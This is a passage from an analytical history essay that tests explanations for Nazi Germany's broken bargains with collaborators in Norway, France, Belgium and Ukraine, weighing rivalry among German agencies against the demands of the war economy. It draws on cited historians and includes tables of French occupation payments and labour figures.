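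Historians did not adopt Neumann's idea at once. According to Mommsen (2009), in *Changing Historical Perspectives on the Nazi Dictatorship*, the theory of totalitarian dictatorship dominated West German research in the early post-war years. Martin Broszat moved away from that theory in his 1969 history of the Nazi state, which described how Hitler kept creating special authorities that eroded the ordinary government, especially during the war.

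The usual definition of polycracy comes from Hüttenberger's *Policracia nacionalsocialista* (1992), the Spanish translation of an essay he published in German in 1976. He used the term for a number of largely autonomous holders of power who can come into conflict under certain conditions. Their relations depend on how strong each of them is at the time, not on a constitution they all recognise. To count as a holder of power, a group needs a political interest of its own, an awareness of itself as a group, and the means to get its way against the others. Hüttenberger wanted to replace the picture of a state that Hitler controlled tightly from the top, but he also called his concept descriptive, meaning that it identifies the competitors without by itself explaining which of them won.

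Mommsen went further than Hüttenberger and called Hitler a "weak dictator" who avoided decisions and was often unsure of himself. Historians such as Eberhard Jäckel and Klaus Hildebrand argued instead that Hitler formed firm aims early and that these aims determined what Germany did. Most historians now accept that Hitler's rule coexisted with the rule of many. According to Hachtmann, they still disagree about whether Hitler was a kind of notary, who certified compromises that others had reached, or shaped policy himself. Hachtmann thinks that he shaped it, and that "weak dictator" is misleading.

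Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, offered a way to combine the two views. He took the phrase from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the food ministry, who said that Hitler could hardly order everything he meant to achieve, and that everyone had a duty to "work towards" him. Officials guessed what Hitler wanted and competed to provide it. For example, Hitler told his party bosses in annexed Poland that he asked only for a report in ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, then raced to achieve this. In 1942 Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Others thought Hitler should decide, but Greiser replied that he saw no need to ask him again.

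Kershaw's argument about the radicalisation of the regime also matters for collaborators, though he was not writing about them. If officials got ahead by anticipating Hitler's wishes, and Hitler admired harshness, then their rivalry favoured harsher policies. Greiser could impress Hitler by expelling Poles faster than Forster did, but neither man could have impressed him by getting the Poles better terms.

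Rivalry within the government is not enough to explain why Germany broke its bargains, since democracies with quarrelsome ministries sign treaties and keep them. The British historian Michael Burleigh thinks that polycracy, if it means only a variety of institutions with overlapping tasks, is a feature of modern industrial societies. But most governments can turn one minister's promise into a commitment for all of them, usually through a cabinet. According to Kershaw, the German cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938, and no other body took over its work. Hitler chaired no formal committees. Even Hans Lammers, who ran the Reich Chancellery and was the only link between Hitler and the ministries, had to beg an adjutant for an appointment in October 1938 because he had not been able to report properly for almost seven weeks. So when a German official promised something to a collaborator,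 the rest of the government had no procedure for adopting the promise or openly rejecting it.

This rivalry could ruin a bargain in three ways. An agency could promise what it had no authority to deliver. Different agencies could back rival collaborators and play them off against each other. And an agency that gained control of a country could disown a deal its predecessor had made there.

### Promises without authority

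Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied eastern territories, wanted to use the non-Russian peoples of the Soviet Union against the Russians. He imagined Ukraine as a state under German protection. At Hitler's meeting of 16 July 1941, Rosenberg suggested that Germany start with culture in Ukraine by encouraging Ukrainians to take an interest in their own history and founding a university in Kiev. Göring replied that Germany had to secure its food supply first.

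Rosenberg and Göring then disagreed about who should be Reich commissioner in Ukraine. According to Bormann's notes, Rosenberg wanted Fritz Sauckel, the party boss of Thuringia, and Göring argued for Erich Koch, the party boss of East Prussia. Rosenberg worried that Koch would not follow his instructions. Göring answered that Rosenberg could not guide the commissioners' every step, and that they would have to work quite independently. Hitler expected Ukraine to be the most important territory for the next three years, and gave it to Koch.

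Rosenberg had been right to worry about Koch. Koch was formally his subordinate, but he kept his post in East Prussia, where Hitler had his headquarters, and could reach Hitler directly or through Bormann. He governed from the provincial town of Rovno instead of Kiev, allowed Ukrainian children only four years of school, and told his officials that Ukrainians were there to work for Germany.

The promise that Rosenberg most clearly could not deliver concerned land. In February 1942 his ministry announced that the Soviet collective farms would gradually give way to cooperatives, in which peasants would farm plots of their own. Many Ukrainian peasants wanted this more than they wanted a national government. But Koch's administration had to deliver grain, which was easier to collect from large farms, so it carried out the reform as slowly as it could. Rosenberg complained to Hitler for more than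 a year. On 19 May 1943 Hitler called both men to his headquarters and largely sided with Koch, but he dismissed neither of them.

Rosenberg later presented himself as the Ukrainians' friend, but he was friendly only compared with Koch. He and Koch disagreed about how to treat Ukrainians under German rule, and Rosenberg had no plan to recognise the government that Bandera's followers had proclaimed. Rivalry can therefore explain why Ukrainian peasants did not get the land reform, but hardly why Germany denied the nationalists a state.

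Abetz's position in Paris looked much stronger than Rosenberg's in Ukraine. In August 1940 Ribbentrop told the high command that Abetz alone was responsible for political questions in both zones of France. But other agencies controlled most of what Vichy wanted. The army controlled the demarcation line and the prisoners, a separate armistice commission in Wiesbaden handled the treaty, and Göring's officials wanted French goods. Abetz could invite French ministers to the embassy, listen sympathetically and pass on their requests. He hinted to Pétain that dismissing Weygand would make the occupation milder, but the agencies he was speaking for had not agreed to anything.

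Abetz could mislead Vichy even when he was sincere, because the Germans most willing to talk about partnership often had the least control over what it would have required. French ministers preferred talking to Abetz rather than Göring, so they got too hopeful a picture of German policy.

### Rival sponsors in Flanders and Paris

In Belgium, the military administration needed people to run the towns. Its civilian chief, Eggert Reeder, relied on De Clercq's Vlaams Nationaal Verbond (VNV), which had won about 15 per cent of the Flemish vote in 1939 and had enough members to fill posts. The administration put VNV members in charge of town halls on its own authority.

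The VNV's hope of joining Flanders to the Netherlands conflicted with Himmler's Germanic plans, so the SS sponsored a competitor, DeVlag (*Deutsch-Vlämische Arbeitsgemeinschaft*, or German-Flemish Working Group). DeVlag had started before the war as a society for cultural exchange. Led by Jef Van de Wiele and backed by Gottlob Berger, the SS recruiting chief, it became a political movement that wanted Germany to annex Flanders.

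The VNV responded by offering the Germans more help. De Clercq helped to recruit Flemings for the eastern front, partly so that the SS would not be the only one recruiting them. He soon complained to the SS that German instructors were insulting and mistreating his volunteers. After he died in October 1942, his successor, Hendrik Elias, tried to work with the military administration to keep out a Nazi civilian government. In 1943 Elias stopped recruiting for the Waffen-SS, the armed branch of the SS, but VNV mayors stayed in office.

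The SS pressed for a Reich commissioner in Brussels and suggested either Terboven or Ernst Kaltenbrunner, a senior SS and police leader in Austria. Hitler was ready to agree until the autumn of 1942, when he postponed the change. On 13 July 1944, five weeks after the Allies landed in Normandy, a civil administration under Josef Grohé, the party boss of Cologne, replaced the military one. The SS and DeVlag had won, and Germany declared Flanders part of the Reich. Within two months the Allies had liberated nearly all of Belgium, and Van de Wiele had fled to Germany.

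Paris had even more competitors. Aglan and colleagues list eight collaborationist parties and groups, not counting the Breton separatists. Abetz favoured Marcel Déat's party, which he could use to put pressure on Vichy. The SS security police cultivated Eugène Deloncle, the leader of a smaller and more violent movement, and gave his men the explosives they used to attack seven Paris synagogues in October 1941. The military commander, Otto von Stülpnagel, was furious because he was responsible for order in the city and nobody had told him. Bernhard Payr, head of the literature department in Rosenberg's office, thought only two Frenchmen could become model collaborators: Déat among the politicians and Jacques Benoist-Méchin among the intellectuals.

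One might expect competition between sponsors to help a collaborator, because each has a reason to offer more than the others. To some extent the army and the SS did compete this way for Flemish support, with posts, money, uniforms and newspapers. Harald Knudsen, Quisling's secretary, made a similar claim about Norway after the war. *The Kriegsmarine, Quisling and Terboven* (Mispelkamp, 1985), a thesis on the German navy's part in the occupation, reports his view that nearly every German organization had its own idea of how to run the country, so Quisling could choose what suited Norway best. Knudsen had an obvious interest in making Quisling look independent, but the idea is not absurd.

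The rival German agencies competed for collaborators but could not offer them what mattered most. Reeder could appoint a mayor and Berger could commission an officer, but only Hitler could create a Flemish state. The agencies also had plenty of collaborators to choose from, and could switch to one who asked for less. DeVlag appealed to the SS because it did not want a Flemish state at all.

### Norway: each agency undoes the last one's work

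Quisling reached Hitler by going around the Foreign Office. When he came to Berlin in December 1939, he first tried to see Ernst von Weizsäcker, the ministry's state secretary, who had known him as Norwegian defence minister. Weizsäcker did not think one could talk politics with Quisling and advised that nobody in a responsible position receive him. Quisling then turned to Rosenberg, who knew that his own standing in the party was weak, so he sent Quisling to Grand Admiral Raeder, the head of the navy, who was already interested in Norwegian bases. Quisling told Raeder that a British landing was coming. Raeder reported this to Hitler the next day, and Hitler saw Quisling on 13 December and again a few days later.

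At their second meeting, Quisling asked Hitler for help and Hitler agreed. The help was mainly money for propaganda, which was to come from the Foreign Office, although it had earlier refused to see Quisling. Rosenberg was to manage the political contacts, and he sent an assistant, Hans Scheidt, to work beside Richard Schreiber, the naval attaché in Oslo. General Halder wrote in his diary on 1 January that Quisling had nobody behind him.

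Hitler did not plan the invasion around Quisling. But Norwegian gunners in the Oslo fjord sank the cruiser *Blücher*, which was carrying many of the officials who were supposed to take over the capital, and the king and government escaped. Quisling declared himself prime minister that evening. Schreiber told the Foreign Office that Quisling was the obvious choice. The German envoy, Curt Bräuer, still had to persuade King Haakon to stop fighting, and on 10 April the king told him that Quisling would have to resign before serious talks could begin.

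According to Mispelkamp, Bräuer advised Ribbentrop on 13 April to reconsider German support for Quisling, who had not managed to form a working government even with German troops to support him. Bräuer had already found a replacement in a group of prominent Norwegians around Paal Berg, the chief justice, which was ready to run civil affairs in the occupied area. Schreiber tried to save Quisling by getting Albert Hagelin, a Quisling supporter, a seat on a naval flight to Berlin, where Hagelin found Hitler undecided. The Foreign Office sent out another diplomat, Theodor Habicht, who agreed with Bräuer. Hitler dropped Quisling on 14 April, and Berg's Administrative Council took over the next day. Ribbentrop told Bräuer that Hitler still wanted to keep Quisling in reserve, in case the council did not do what Germany wanted.

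Bräuer's deal lasted little longer than Quisling's government. When Hitler heard on 17 April that the king had rejected the deal, he said Bräuer's career was finished. Göring suggested appointing a Reich commissioner and recommended Terboven, who had quarrelled with Rosenberg and the navy before the war. On 22 April Raeder asked Hitler to have Terboven work with Quisling, and Hitler said Terboven already had instructions to do so.

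At first Terboven got on well with Admiral Hermann Boehm, the navy's commander in Norway. They met on 27 April and agreed on payment for Norwegian shipyards and on which fishing boats the navy could take. Conflict began in late June, when Terboven tried to take control of both the Norwegian administration and the leadership of Quisling's party. The navy and a rival party official, presumably Rosenberg, obstructed him. Quisling went to Germany that summer and won Hitler's support when they met in August. In September Terboven replaced the Administrative Council, mostly with Quisling's supporters, only five months after Germany had recognised it.

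The council's members had more reason to feel cheated than Quisling did. They had taken on an unpopular task because they believed it might lead to an arrangement with the king.

Terboven and the navy kept quarrelling. Goebbels wrote in November 1940 that Hitler was not fully satisfied with Terboven, but that the navy had probably misled him. In March 1941 Terboven and Boehm blamed each other for a British raid on the Lofoten Islands. Boehm wanted a semi-independent Norway under Quisling, while Terboven wanted Norwegians in office only as figureheads. Mispelkamp nevertheless concludes that they disagreed over form, not substance. This may be slightly overstated, since a semi-independent government would have been worth having. But both men assumed that Norway would serve Germany, and neither could have ended the occupation.

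The navy's support for Quisling also wavered. On the day of his coup, the naval command noted in its war diary that he had no support among the Norwegian people, and on 13 April it recommended dismissing him. Nine days later Raeder complained that Bräuer and the army commander had not backed Quisling enough.

### Hitler as the judge of these disputes

The main objection to the explanation from rivalry is that Hitler could have ended any of these disputes with an order. He appointed the commissioners and could recall them. According to a review in The Independent of Kershaw's biography of Hitler, nobody could win an administrative conflict without Hitler's backing. If Hitler had the final say, the collaborators failed because of what he decided, and his subordinates' quarrels explain only the delay and confusion.

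Hitler's decisions allow a rough test of whether rivalry among his agencies stopped concessions to collaborators. If it did, he should have granted concessions when the agencies agreed with one another, and concessions should have stalled when the agencies were divided.

| Question | Who wanted the milder course | Who wanted the harsher one | What Hitler did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better terms for France, autumn 1940 | The navy, the head of the army, the high command's operations staff | Italy, which had claims on French territory | Refused |
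| Expulsions from Lorraine, autumn 1940 | Abetz and the army in France | Bürckel | Backed Bürckel |
| Norwegian prisoners of war, May 1940 | Schreiber and Raeder | Apparently nobody | Approved their release |
| Quisling's party, summer 1940 | The navy, Rosenberg | Terboven | Gave it most of the ministries and left Terboven in charge |
| Treatment of Ukrainians, 1941–43 | Rosenberg | Koch, Göring, Bormann | Mostly backed Koch |
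| Civil administration in Belgium, 1942–44 | The military administration, which wanted to stay | Himmler | Waited nearly two years, then replaced it |

The French case from the autumn of 1940 is the strongest evidence against the rivalry explanation. For once the armed services largely agreed with one another, and Abetz also favoured closer cooperation, but Hitler still refused. He could move quickly when he liked an idea, as he did with the release of the Norwegian prisoners, which required little of Germany and committed it to nothing. Schreiber suggested in his last report as attaché that the men go home on their word of honour, Raeder showed the report to Hitler, and by 9 May Schreiber could record that Hitler had given the order.

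Hachtmann gives another reason to doubt that disorder alone was to blame. He argues that historians who describe the regime as falling apart from the start cannot easily explain how it held out for almost six years against economically stronger enemies and committed crimes on such a scale. The agencies must have found ways to work together. The SS, the embassy and the army did so when they deported Jews from France, and they could presumably also have worked together to reduce traffic controls on the demarcation line, had Hitler wanted them to.

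Defenders of the explanation can answer that the people around Hitler influenced his decisions. Kershaw cites research by the historian Dieter Rebentisch, who found that Hitler intervened in civilian affairs more often than scholars once thought, but usually because one of the few leaders with regular access had prompted him and told him one side of the story. Fritz Wiedemann, a former adjutant, recalled getting decisions on important matters without Hitler ever asking for the files. *Hopping in His Matchbox*, in the *London Review of Books*, describes Nazi institutions competing to make up Hitler's mind for him. On Ukraine, Koch and Bormann could reach Hitler far more easily than Rosenberg could, so although the ruling of May 1943 was Hitler's own, he had mostly heard one version of the facts.

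This explanation fits Ukraine better than France. Raeder and others repeatedly made the case to Hitler for concessions to France, and he understood it. Even in Ukraine, Hitler favoured Koch partly because of what Bormann told him and partly because Koch's methods were close to what Hitler had demanded at the meeting of July 1941.

### Did the rivalries serve Hitler?

Another reply to the objection is that Hitler could have ended the rivalries but kept them going because they were useful to him. Karl Dietrich Bracher wrote in 1956 that the confused struggle between the power groups gave Hitler his key position. Each group needed him against the others. Hachtmann agrees, and compares Hitler with Robert Ley, the head of the Nazi labour organization, who deliberately let his deputies fight one another, partly so that none would become strong enough to replace him.

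Kershaw thinks the disorder followed from the way Hitler ruled, rather than from a systematic policy of divide and rule. On his account, Hitler disliked paperwork, believed that the stronger side in a struggle should win, and tended not to take sides until it had. Staying out of disputes also protected his image of infallibility, because people would blame him if he backed a policy that turned out badly.

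The evidence on collaborators partly supports both views. Hitler was acting deliberately when he kept Quisling in reserve in April 1940 and when he welcomed the number of rival parties in France. His delay over Belgium looks more like indecision. In Ukraine he seems to have had no particular use for the quarrel and never got round to removing a minister whose policy he had rejected.

Hitler's refusal to settle anything before final victory could have driven collaborators away. Whether or not he intended it, the rivalry among German agencies made this less likely. Because the agencies had different policies, a disappointed collaborator could blame one and hope for better from another, without concluding that Germany as a whole had refused him. Quisling blamed Terboven and kept appealing to Hitler. Vichy blamed the army and Göring and kept talking to Abetz. Elias blamed the SS and stayed with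 the generals.

Hitler could also let his subordinates encourage collaborators without being responsible for what they said. Germany got rid of Weygand, for instance, without Hitler breaking a promise of his own. As an explanation, the rivalry is hard to separate from Hitler's refusal to commit himself. If he tolerated rival agencies because they let him keep his options open, then rivalry was one way he avoided commitment rather than a separate cause.

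### When rivalry would have mattered

Rivalry among German agencies does not fully explain what collaborators received, because having a single agency in charge helped them only if that agency wanted a local partner. Collaborators fared relatively well in Denmark, where the Foreign Office handled relations for most of the first three years, and in Flanders, where the VNV kept its town halls as long as the army ran Belgium. But Wagner had almost undivided control of Alsace, and he used it to make the region German as fast as he could.

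Deals within an agency's own powers should also have been more reliable than deals that needed Hitler's consent. They seem to have been, which explains why collaborators were more likely to get a mayor's office, a salary or a newspaper than a treaty. It also means that rivalry accounts mainly for the smaller disappointments. It does not explain the serious breaches of the French armistice, all of which Hitler personally ordered.

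Finally, if rivalry explains the broken bargains, a collaborator's fortunes should have risen and fallen with those of his German sponsor. Vlasov did better once Himmler changed his mind about him in 1944, and DeVlag got the annexation it had asked for when the SS prevailed in Belgium. Quisling fits less well, because Hitler gave him the promise of independence in April 1943, when he had hardly any powerful friends in Germany. Raeder had resigned as head of the navy in January, Boehm had lost his command in Norway in March, and Rosenberg had little influence left. Quisling's rival Terboven was still in charge in Oslo.

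## The demands of the war economy

The German agencies quarrelled over who should control the occupied countries, but nearly all wanted money, goods or workers from those countries. The fourth explanation for the failed bargains starts from this need. Germany had gone to war with tiny reserves of foreign currency and too few raw materials, and when it failed to defeat Britain in 1940 it faced a long war under a naval blockade. White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, a chapter on the economic consequences of the occupation for France, doubts that Germany could have supplied a two-front war without what it took from the rest of Europe.

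If so, Germany had little to offer collaborators, because they were mostly asking for what it was taking. Germany would have lost farm workers by sending French prisoners home and food by leaving grain in France.

### How France paid

Germany set France's occupation costs in marks, at 20 million a day. During the fighting in May 1940 it had fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, so the daily bill came to 400 million francs. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) cites an estimate by the economic historian Alan Milward that this rate overvalued the mark by about half. At a fairer rate of about 13 francs, the daily bill would have been about 270 million francs. The rate also let Germans who paid in marks buy French goods for roughly two-thirds of their value.

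The charge was far higher than the cost of keeping German troops in France. French negotiators protested that the Germans could buy the whole country with this much money. Hans Hemmen, who led the German economic delegation, admitted that the payments were very heavy and reminded the French of what the Treaty of Versailles had demanded from Germany.

After some looting in 1940, the Germans paid for most of what they took. The Banque de France, the French central bank, created francs and credited them to a German account, and the Germans spent them on French goods. So much new money would normally have pushed up prices and reduced what the Germans could buy with each franc. Vichy tried hard to prevent this by freezing wages and prices, rationing goods, and pressing banks and savers to buy government bonds. It used the proceeds to repay the Banque de France. Over the whole occupation, France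 covered 30 per cent of the cost with taxes, 36 per cent by borrowing and 34 per cent with new money.

French officials accepted this burden partly because they expected to live in a German Europe. Yves Bouthillier, the finance minister until 1942, wanted France to come out of the war with a stable economy and a place in the new order. Yves Bréart de Boisanger, the governor of the Banque de France, explained that purely as a financier he would soon have asked the government to suspend the payments, but he did not because he thought the two countries had to be reconciled. The hope of a later partnership, which Germany had never firmly promised, helped to protect the value of the money Germany was taking. France might have resisted by letting inflation rise, although Germany could have responded by raising the charge.

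Germany also took goods through trade. A German importer paid marks into an account in Germany, and the French exporter received newly issued francs in France. Germany owed the marks to the French state, which could use them only to buy German goods, and Germany sent far less than it took. By the end of 1943 Germany owed France 118.8 billion francs under this arrangement. This debt was one of the few German obligations with an exact amount, and Pierre Cathala, Bouthillier's successor, still maintained that December that Germany would pay it one day.

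### Why the lack of a peace treaty mattered

The armistice left the payments and the prisoners in German hands, and Germany, as the occupier, could dictate the exchange rate. Without a peace treaty, Vichy could do little about any of these. A treaty might have been harsh, but it would probably have sent the prisoners home and replaced the daily charge with a fixed sum.

After the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, Germany demanded a fixed sum of 5 billion francs from France, about a quarter of the country's annual output. France borrowed part of the money abroad and paid ahead of schedule. The daily charge that Germany imposed in 1940 had no final total, so France could not end the occupation by paying faster. By the end of 1941, France had paid more than half a year's output, over twice the burden of 1871.

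The prisoners were useful to Germany because they worked there and because their families pressed Vichy to get them back. Germany released many of the original 1.8 million early on, but it still held more than 900,000 in September 1941. It could also make their lives worse. In April 1942, the week Laval returned to power, General Henri Giraud escaped from the fortress of Königstein in Saxony and reached unoccupied France. According to Böhme, Abetz tried to persuade him to go back, and when this failed Hitler took his anger out on all the French prisoners, whose conditions had been fairly liberal until then. Pétain made Giraud promise not to do anything that would strain relations with Germany.

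In May 1941 Darlan got Germany to cut the occupation charge from 400 to 300 million francs a day. Occhino and his co-authors point out that the Germans had been receiving more francs than they could spend, and that France also offered them shares in Polish and Balkan companies. The cut therefore cost Germany very little. Once the war in Russia had used up the surplus, Germany raised the charge to 500 million francs a day, from 15 December 1942.

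### Estimates of what Germany took

| Year | French payments, in billions of francs | Share of French output that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Occhino and colleagues took the payments, including the trade credits, from Milward's research and divided them by estimates of French gross domestic product (GDP). They also converted the payments into 1939 prices, which gave a total of 479 billion francs, or 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. Germany lost nearly all of France in 1944, so the lower share for that year does not mean that it had become more lenient.

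The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The GDP figures leave out the black market, which may have been as large as 15 to 20 per cent of GDP. Including it would lower the 1943 share from 55.5 per cent to about 47. Official prices probably understate inflation, so the total in 1939 francs may be too high. But the payments do not include what German troops seized without compensation, mostly in 1940. When White adds this loot, the total rises to 147 per cent of 1939 GDP.

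In *Occupied Economies* (2012), a comparative study of Europe under German rule, Hein Klemann and Sergei Kudryashov estimate that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth, as Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War*. Klemann and Kudryashov also estimate that money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. In the ERIM interview *Business History meets... Hein Klemann*, Klemann said that production in the occupied countries contributed about 25 per cent of German war spending, or almost 33 per cent with foreign labour included.

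These estimates differ from the French GDP figures mainly in what they measure. Occhino and his co-authors compare money payments with everything France produced, including food and services. Klemann and Kudryashov compare deliveries with industrial output alone, and their figure for war costs covers all the countries that paid Germany. They also try to count goods that people produced in secret. In the Netherlands these came to perhaps 20 to 25 per cent of farm production, which means many people probably ate better than their official rations suggest. In France the official ration for an adult fell as low as 1,200 calories a day.

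In an older estimate, Milward calculated that Germany's income from the occupied countries was equal to 40 per cent of its domestic tax revenue, and that 42 per cent of this income came from France. On these figures, France contributed about a sixth as much as German taxpayers did.

### Workers for prisoners

Until 1942 Germany relied for French labour on prisoners of war and a fairly small number of volunteers. After its army failed to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, Germany needed more soldiers and more foreign workers to fill the jobs they left. In March 1942 Hitler put Fritz Sauckel in charge of finding these workers. Böhme reports that in May Sauckel demanded half a million French workers at very short notice and threatened to use force. Laval had just offered workers to Ribbentrop on his own initiative, but now had to negotiate under threat.

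Laval proposed an exchange, known as the *relève* (relief), in which Germany would release one prisoner for every three skilled workers who volunteered. On 6 June Hitler agreed to release 50,000 prisoners in return for 150,000 workers. Laval announced the scheme on 22 June in a radio speech that also called a German victory desirable. Since the prisoners were already working in Germany, the full exchange would have given Germany a net gain of 100,000 workers.

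Too few people volunteered. At the end of August the Germans issued another ultimatum, and on 4 September Laval pushed a compulsory labour law through his cabinet against strong opposition. Men aged 18 to 50 and many unmarried women aged 21 to 35 could now be sent to work. Laval hoped that if French officials ran the system, the Germans would not round up workers themselves. On 16 February 1943 Vichy created a compulsory labour service, the Service du travail obligatoire, which required two years' work from all men born between 1920 and 1922.

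| French people in Germany | September 1941 | November 1942 | Autumn 1943 | August 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian workers | 48,567 | 134,518 | 649,000 | 654,782 |
| Prisoners of war | 952,000 | 931,000 | 739,000 | 599,967 |

These figures, which Occhino and his co-authors take mostly from the historian Ulrich Herbert, suggest that both sides carried out only part of the exchange before compulsion replaced it. Between September 1941 and November 1942 the number of French civilian workers in Germany grew by about 86,000, well short of the 150,000 agreed, and some of those 86,000 had gone before the exchange began. The number of prisoners fell by 21,000 over the same period, for all reasons combined, so Germany had probably released far fewer than 50,000 by then. The number fell by another 192,000 by the autumn of 1943, but many of these men had not gone home, because Germany was also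 turning prisoners into civilian workers who stayed there.

Laval had failed to supply the volunteers, so Germany did not simply break its word over the exchange. But it would not accept fewer workers. It seems to have treated the exchange as an easy way to get labour, to be tried before force.

Vichy's bargaining does not seem to have protected many workers. According to White, Germany took workers equal to 3.3 per cent of the French population, compared with 3.4 per cent in Belgium and 3.0 per cent in the Netherlands, neither of which had a national government to negotiate for it. Böhme, however, thinks Laval's haggling over demands and deadlines had some success, because the Germans could not run a country as complicated as France without a French government, and did not want to try. Laval may have delayed some departures, but the totals suggest he did not prevent many.

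### Göring's demands of August 1942

On 6 August 1942, while the exchange was still voluntary, Göring called the heads of the German administrations in the occupied countries to the Air Ministry in Berlin. The day before, Nazi party bosses had complained to him that Germans had too little to eat. In February 1946, Soviet prosecutors at Nuremberg read out long extracts from the record of the meeting, and Harvard Law School has put the trial transcript online. The prosecutors chose damaging passages, but the record came from Göring's archive.

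Göring told the officials that their job was to get as much as possible out of the people they governed, and that he did not care if they reported that those people would starve. "This everlasting concern about foreign peoples must cease now, once and for all", he said. He demanded 1.2 million tons of grain from France, which had sent Germany 550,000 tons the year before, and 350,000 tons of meat instead of 135,000.

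He also argued against concessions. The French were polite only because they had to be, he said, and would show their hatred as soon as the British landed. He told the officials that "by your humane measures you will win over none of them". If he was right, leaving more food in France would have deprived Germany of it without winning French support. He also did not care whether the Dutch were Germanic, and he wanted their vegetables for the Ruhr.

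Germany did not necessarily receive the amounts Göring demanded. When he asked for three million tons of grain from the Soviet territories on top of what the armed forces needed, an official named Riecke refused. Riecke also refused two million, and finally agreed to one and a half million.

Two months later Göring made part of the same case in public. As TIME's *GERMANY* reported, he told a harvest festival audience in Berlin that feeding Germans came before feeding any other people, and that the conquered countries fed the whole German army.

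### Would willing partners have given more?

Some German officials thought they could get more out of France by taking less from it directly. The Foreign Office argued early on, when Nazi policy was to leave France with little industry, that the country should contribute more to the war effort. Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in 1942, came to object to Sauckel's labour draft. He wanted French workers to produce for Germany in French factories, and he worried that the draft would drive people to flee and take up arms. Many young men did join the Resistance to avoid it. Speer eventually got Sauckel to exempt workers in certain French plants, and the number of French civilian workers in Germany hardly rose after the autumn of 1943. But Speer was arguing about how best to use French labour, which did not require a better peace for France.

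In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman compared several twentieth-century occupations and concluded that a conqueror can profit from a modern industrial country if it is ruthless enough. He thought that western Europeans had contributed far more per person to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Russians had, partly because their economies were more productive and partly because most of them were willing to go on collaborating. He estimated that a conquered country was worth about half as much economically to the conqueror as a committed ally.

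In his review of the book, *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the international relations scholar Alex Danchev objected that Liberman had defined profit too narrowly. Germany's conquests also brought together the coalition that destroyed it, and Danchev thought the calculation should include this. He was right about conquest as a whole, but his objection matters less for how Germany should have treated France in 1942, when it was already fighting that coalition.

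Klemann largely agrees with Liberman, but says in the ERIM interview that looting the east was unprofitable, because the Soviet Union had supplied Germany with more goods as a neutral country than it did under occupation. He is not convinced that occupying the west was worthwhile either. He believes that Germany would have done better to put more German women to work, and that the resistance provoked by harsh exploitation should be weighed against its gains. His claim about women is hard to test because Germany never employed them on the scale he has in mind.

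Shortages help to explain why Germany took the quicker course of seizing what it needed. A conqueror who expects to hold a country for decades has good reason to look after its farms and factories, but one who needs grain this winter and soldiers next spring may take what is there, even if next year's harvest suffers. Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), an economic history of Nazi Germany, stresses such pressures. Citing Tooze, White notes that by 1944 Germany had brought in 7.9 million foreign workers, a fifth of its labour force.

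Making France a real ally would probably not have doubled what Germany got from it, at least in money, although Liberman's estimate might suggest otherwise. In a later version of their study, which Wilson Quarterly (2008) summarised, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White concluded that the payments were probably the most that a conqueror can take when "a state is left intact". A friendlier France could hardly have paid more, but it might have provided more volunteers for German factories and some of the naval bases that Germany never got.

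### Did exploitation cause the broken bargains?

Germany gained a great deal from not having a peace treaty with France, but the order of events suggests that Hitler refused to make one for other reasons. He put off a peace in the summer of 1940, when he expected a short war and Germany did not yet need to mobilise the French economy fully. For most of the following year, the Germans received more francs than they could spend. They could have cut the occupation costs they charged France at little expense to themselves, but for months they did not.

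The demands of the war economy also cannot explain why Hitler would not promise France a mild peace after the war. Germany could have made such a promise without giving up any grain, money or workers while the war lasted, and the promise might even have made Frenchmen more willing to work in Germany. Hitler had other reasons to withhold it, such as his promises to Italy and his wish to keep France weak.

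The economic explanation is stronger from 1942, when Germany badly needed the labour, food and money that Vichy was asking it to give up. A peace treaty might also have ended payments on which Germany had come to depend. According to Scherner and White, research by Marcel Boldorf and Jonas Scherner shows that a considerable share of the French occupation money paid for the war in the east. Exploitation was probably a by-product of Hitler's refusal to make peace in 1940, but by 1942 it gave him a good reason to keep refusing.

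Economic need also helps explain some smaller disappointments, such as the delayed land reform in Ukraine. It also gave Germany a reason to keep the Paris fascists out of power because, White argues, they would have alienated many French people who were otherwise willing to go along with the occupation.

But economic need does not explain why Germany broke with the Ukrainian nationalists, and may even have been a reason to accept a Ukrainian government. Germany had found that a French government could extract money and labour from its own people with few German troops to help, and a Ukrainian government might have done the same with grain. According to the Wilson Center's summary of Klemann and Kudryashov's *Occupied Economies*, the choice between plundering a country and using it for production depended on economic need, but also on individual leaders, the military situation, disputes between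 Berlin and the occupation authorities, and racism. In western Europe and the Czech lands, Germany mostly chose production.

### As the war went badly

If economic need drove German policy, Germany should have demanded more and conceded less as its position worsened, even though a government that is losing a war has more reason to seek support. France fits this prediction. After the winter of 1942–43, French payments rose from 37 to more than 55 per cent of output within a year, and compulsory labour replaced the exchange of workers for prisoners.

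Germany's widespread shortages would also have made it prefer promises that required it to give up nothing during the war. Hitler's April 1943 promise of Norwegian independence was one of these, because it left the occupation and its costs in place. The shortages would have given Germany reason to want Russians more as workers than as allied soldiers, as Hitler did.

If the demands of the war economy explain the broken bargains, Germany should have become more generous about a territory once it had lost it, since it could no longer take anything from there. When Himmler received Vlasov and the police released Bandera in the autumn of 1944, the Red Army already held nearly all of Ukraine, including that year's harvest.

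## Where Germany kept its word, and what bargaining power explains

An explanation of the bargains Germany broke should account for those it kept. Germany let Denmark keep an elected government for more than three years, and it treated Finland as a partner for most of their common war against the Soviet Union. It recognised Slovakia and Croatia as states, but refused to let the Dutch or the Ukrainians have their own governments.

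### Denmark

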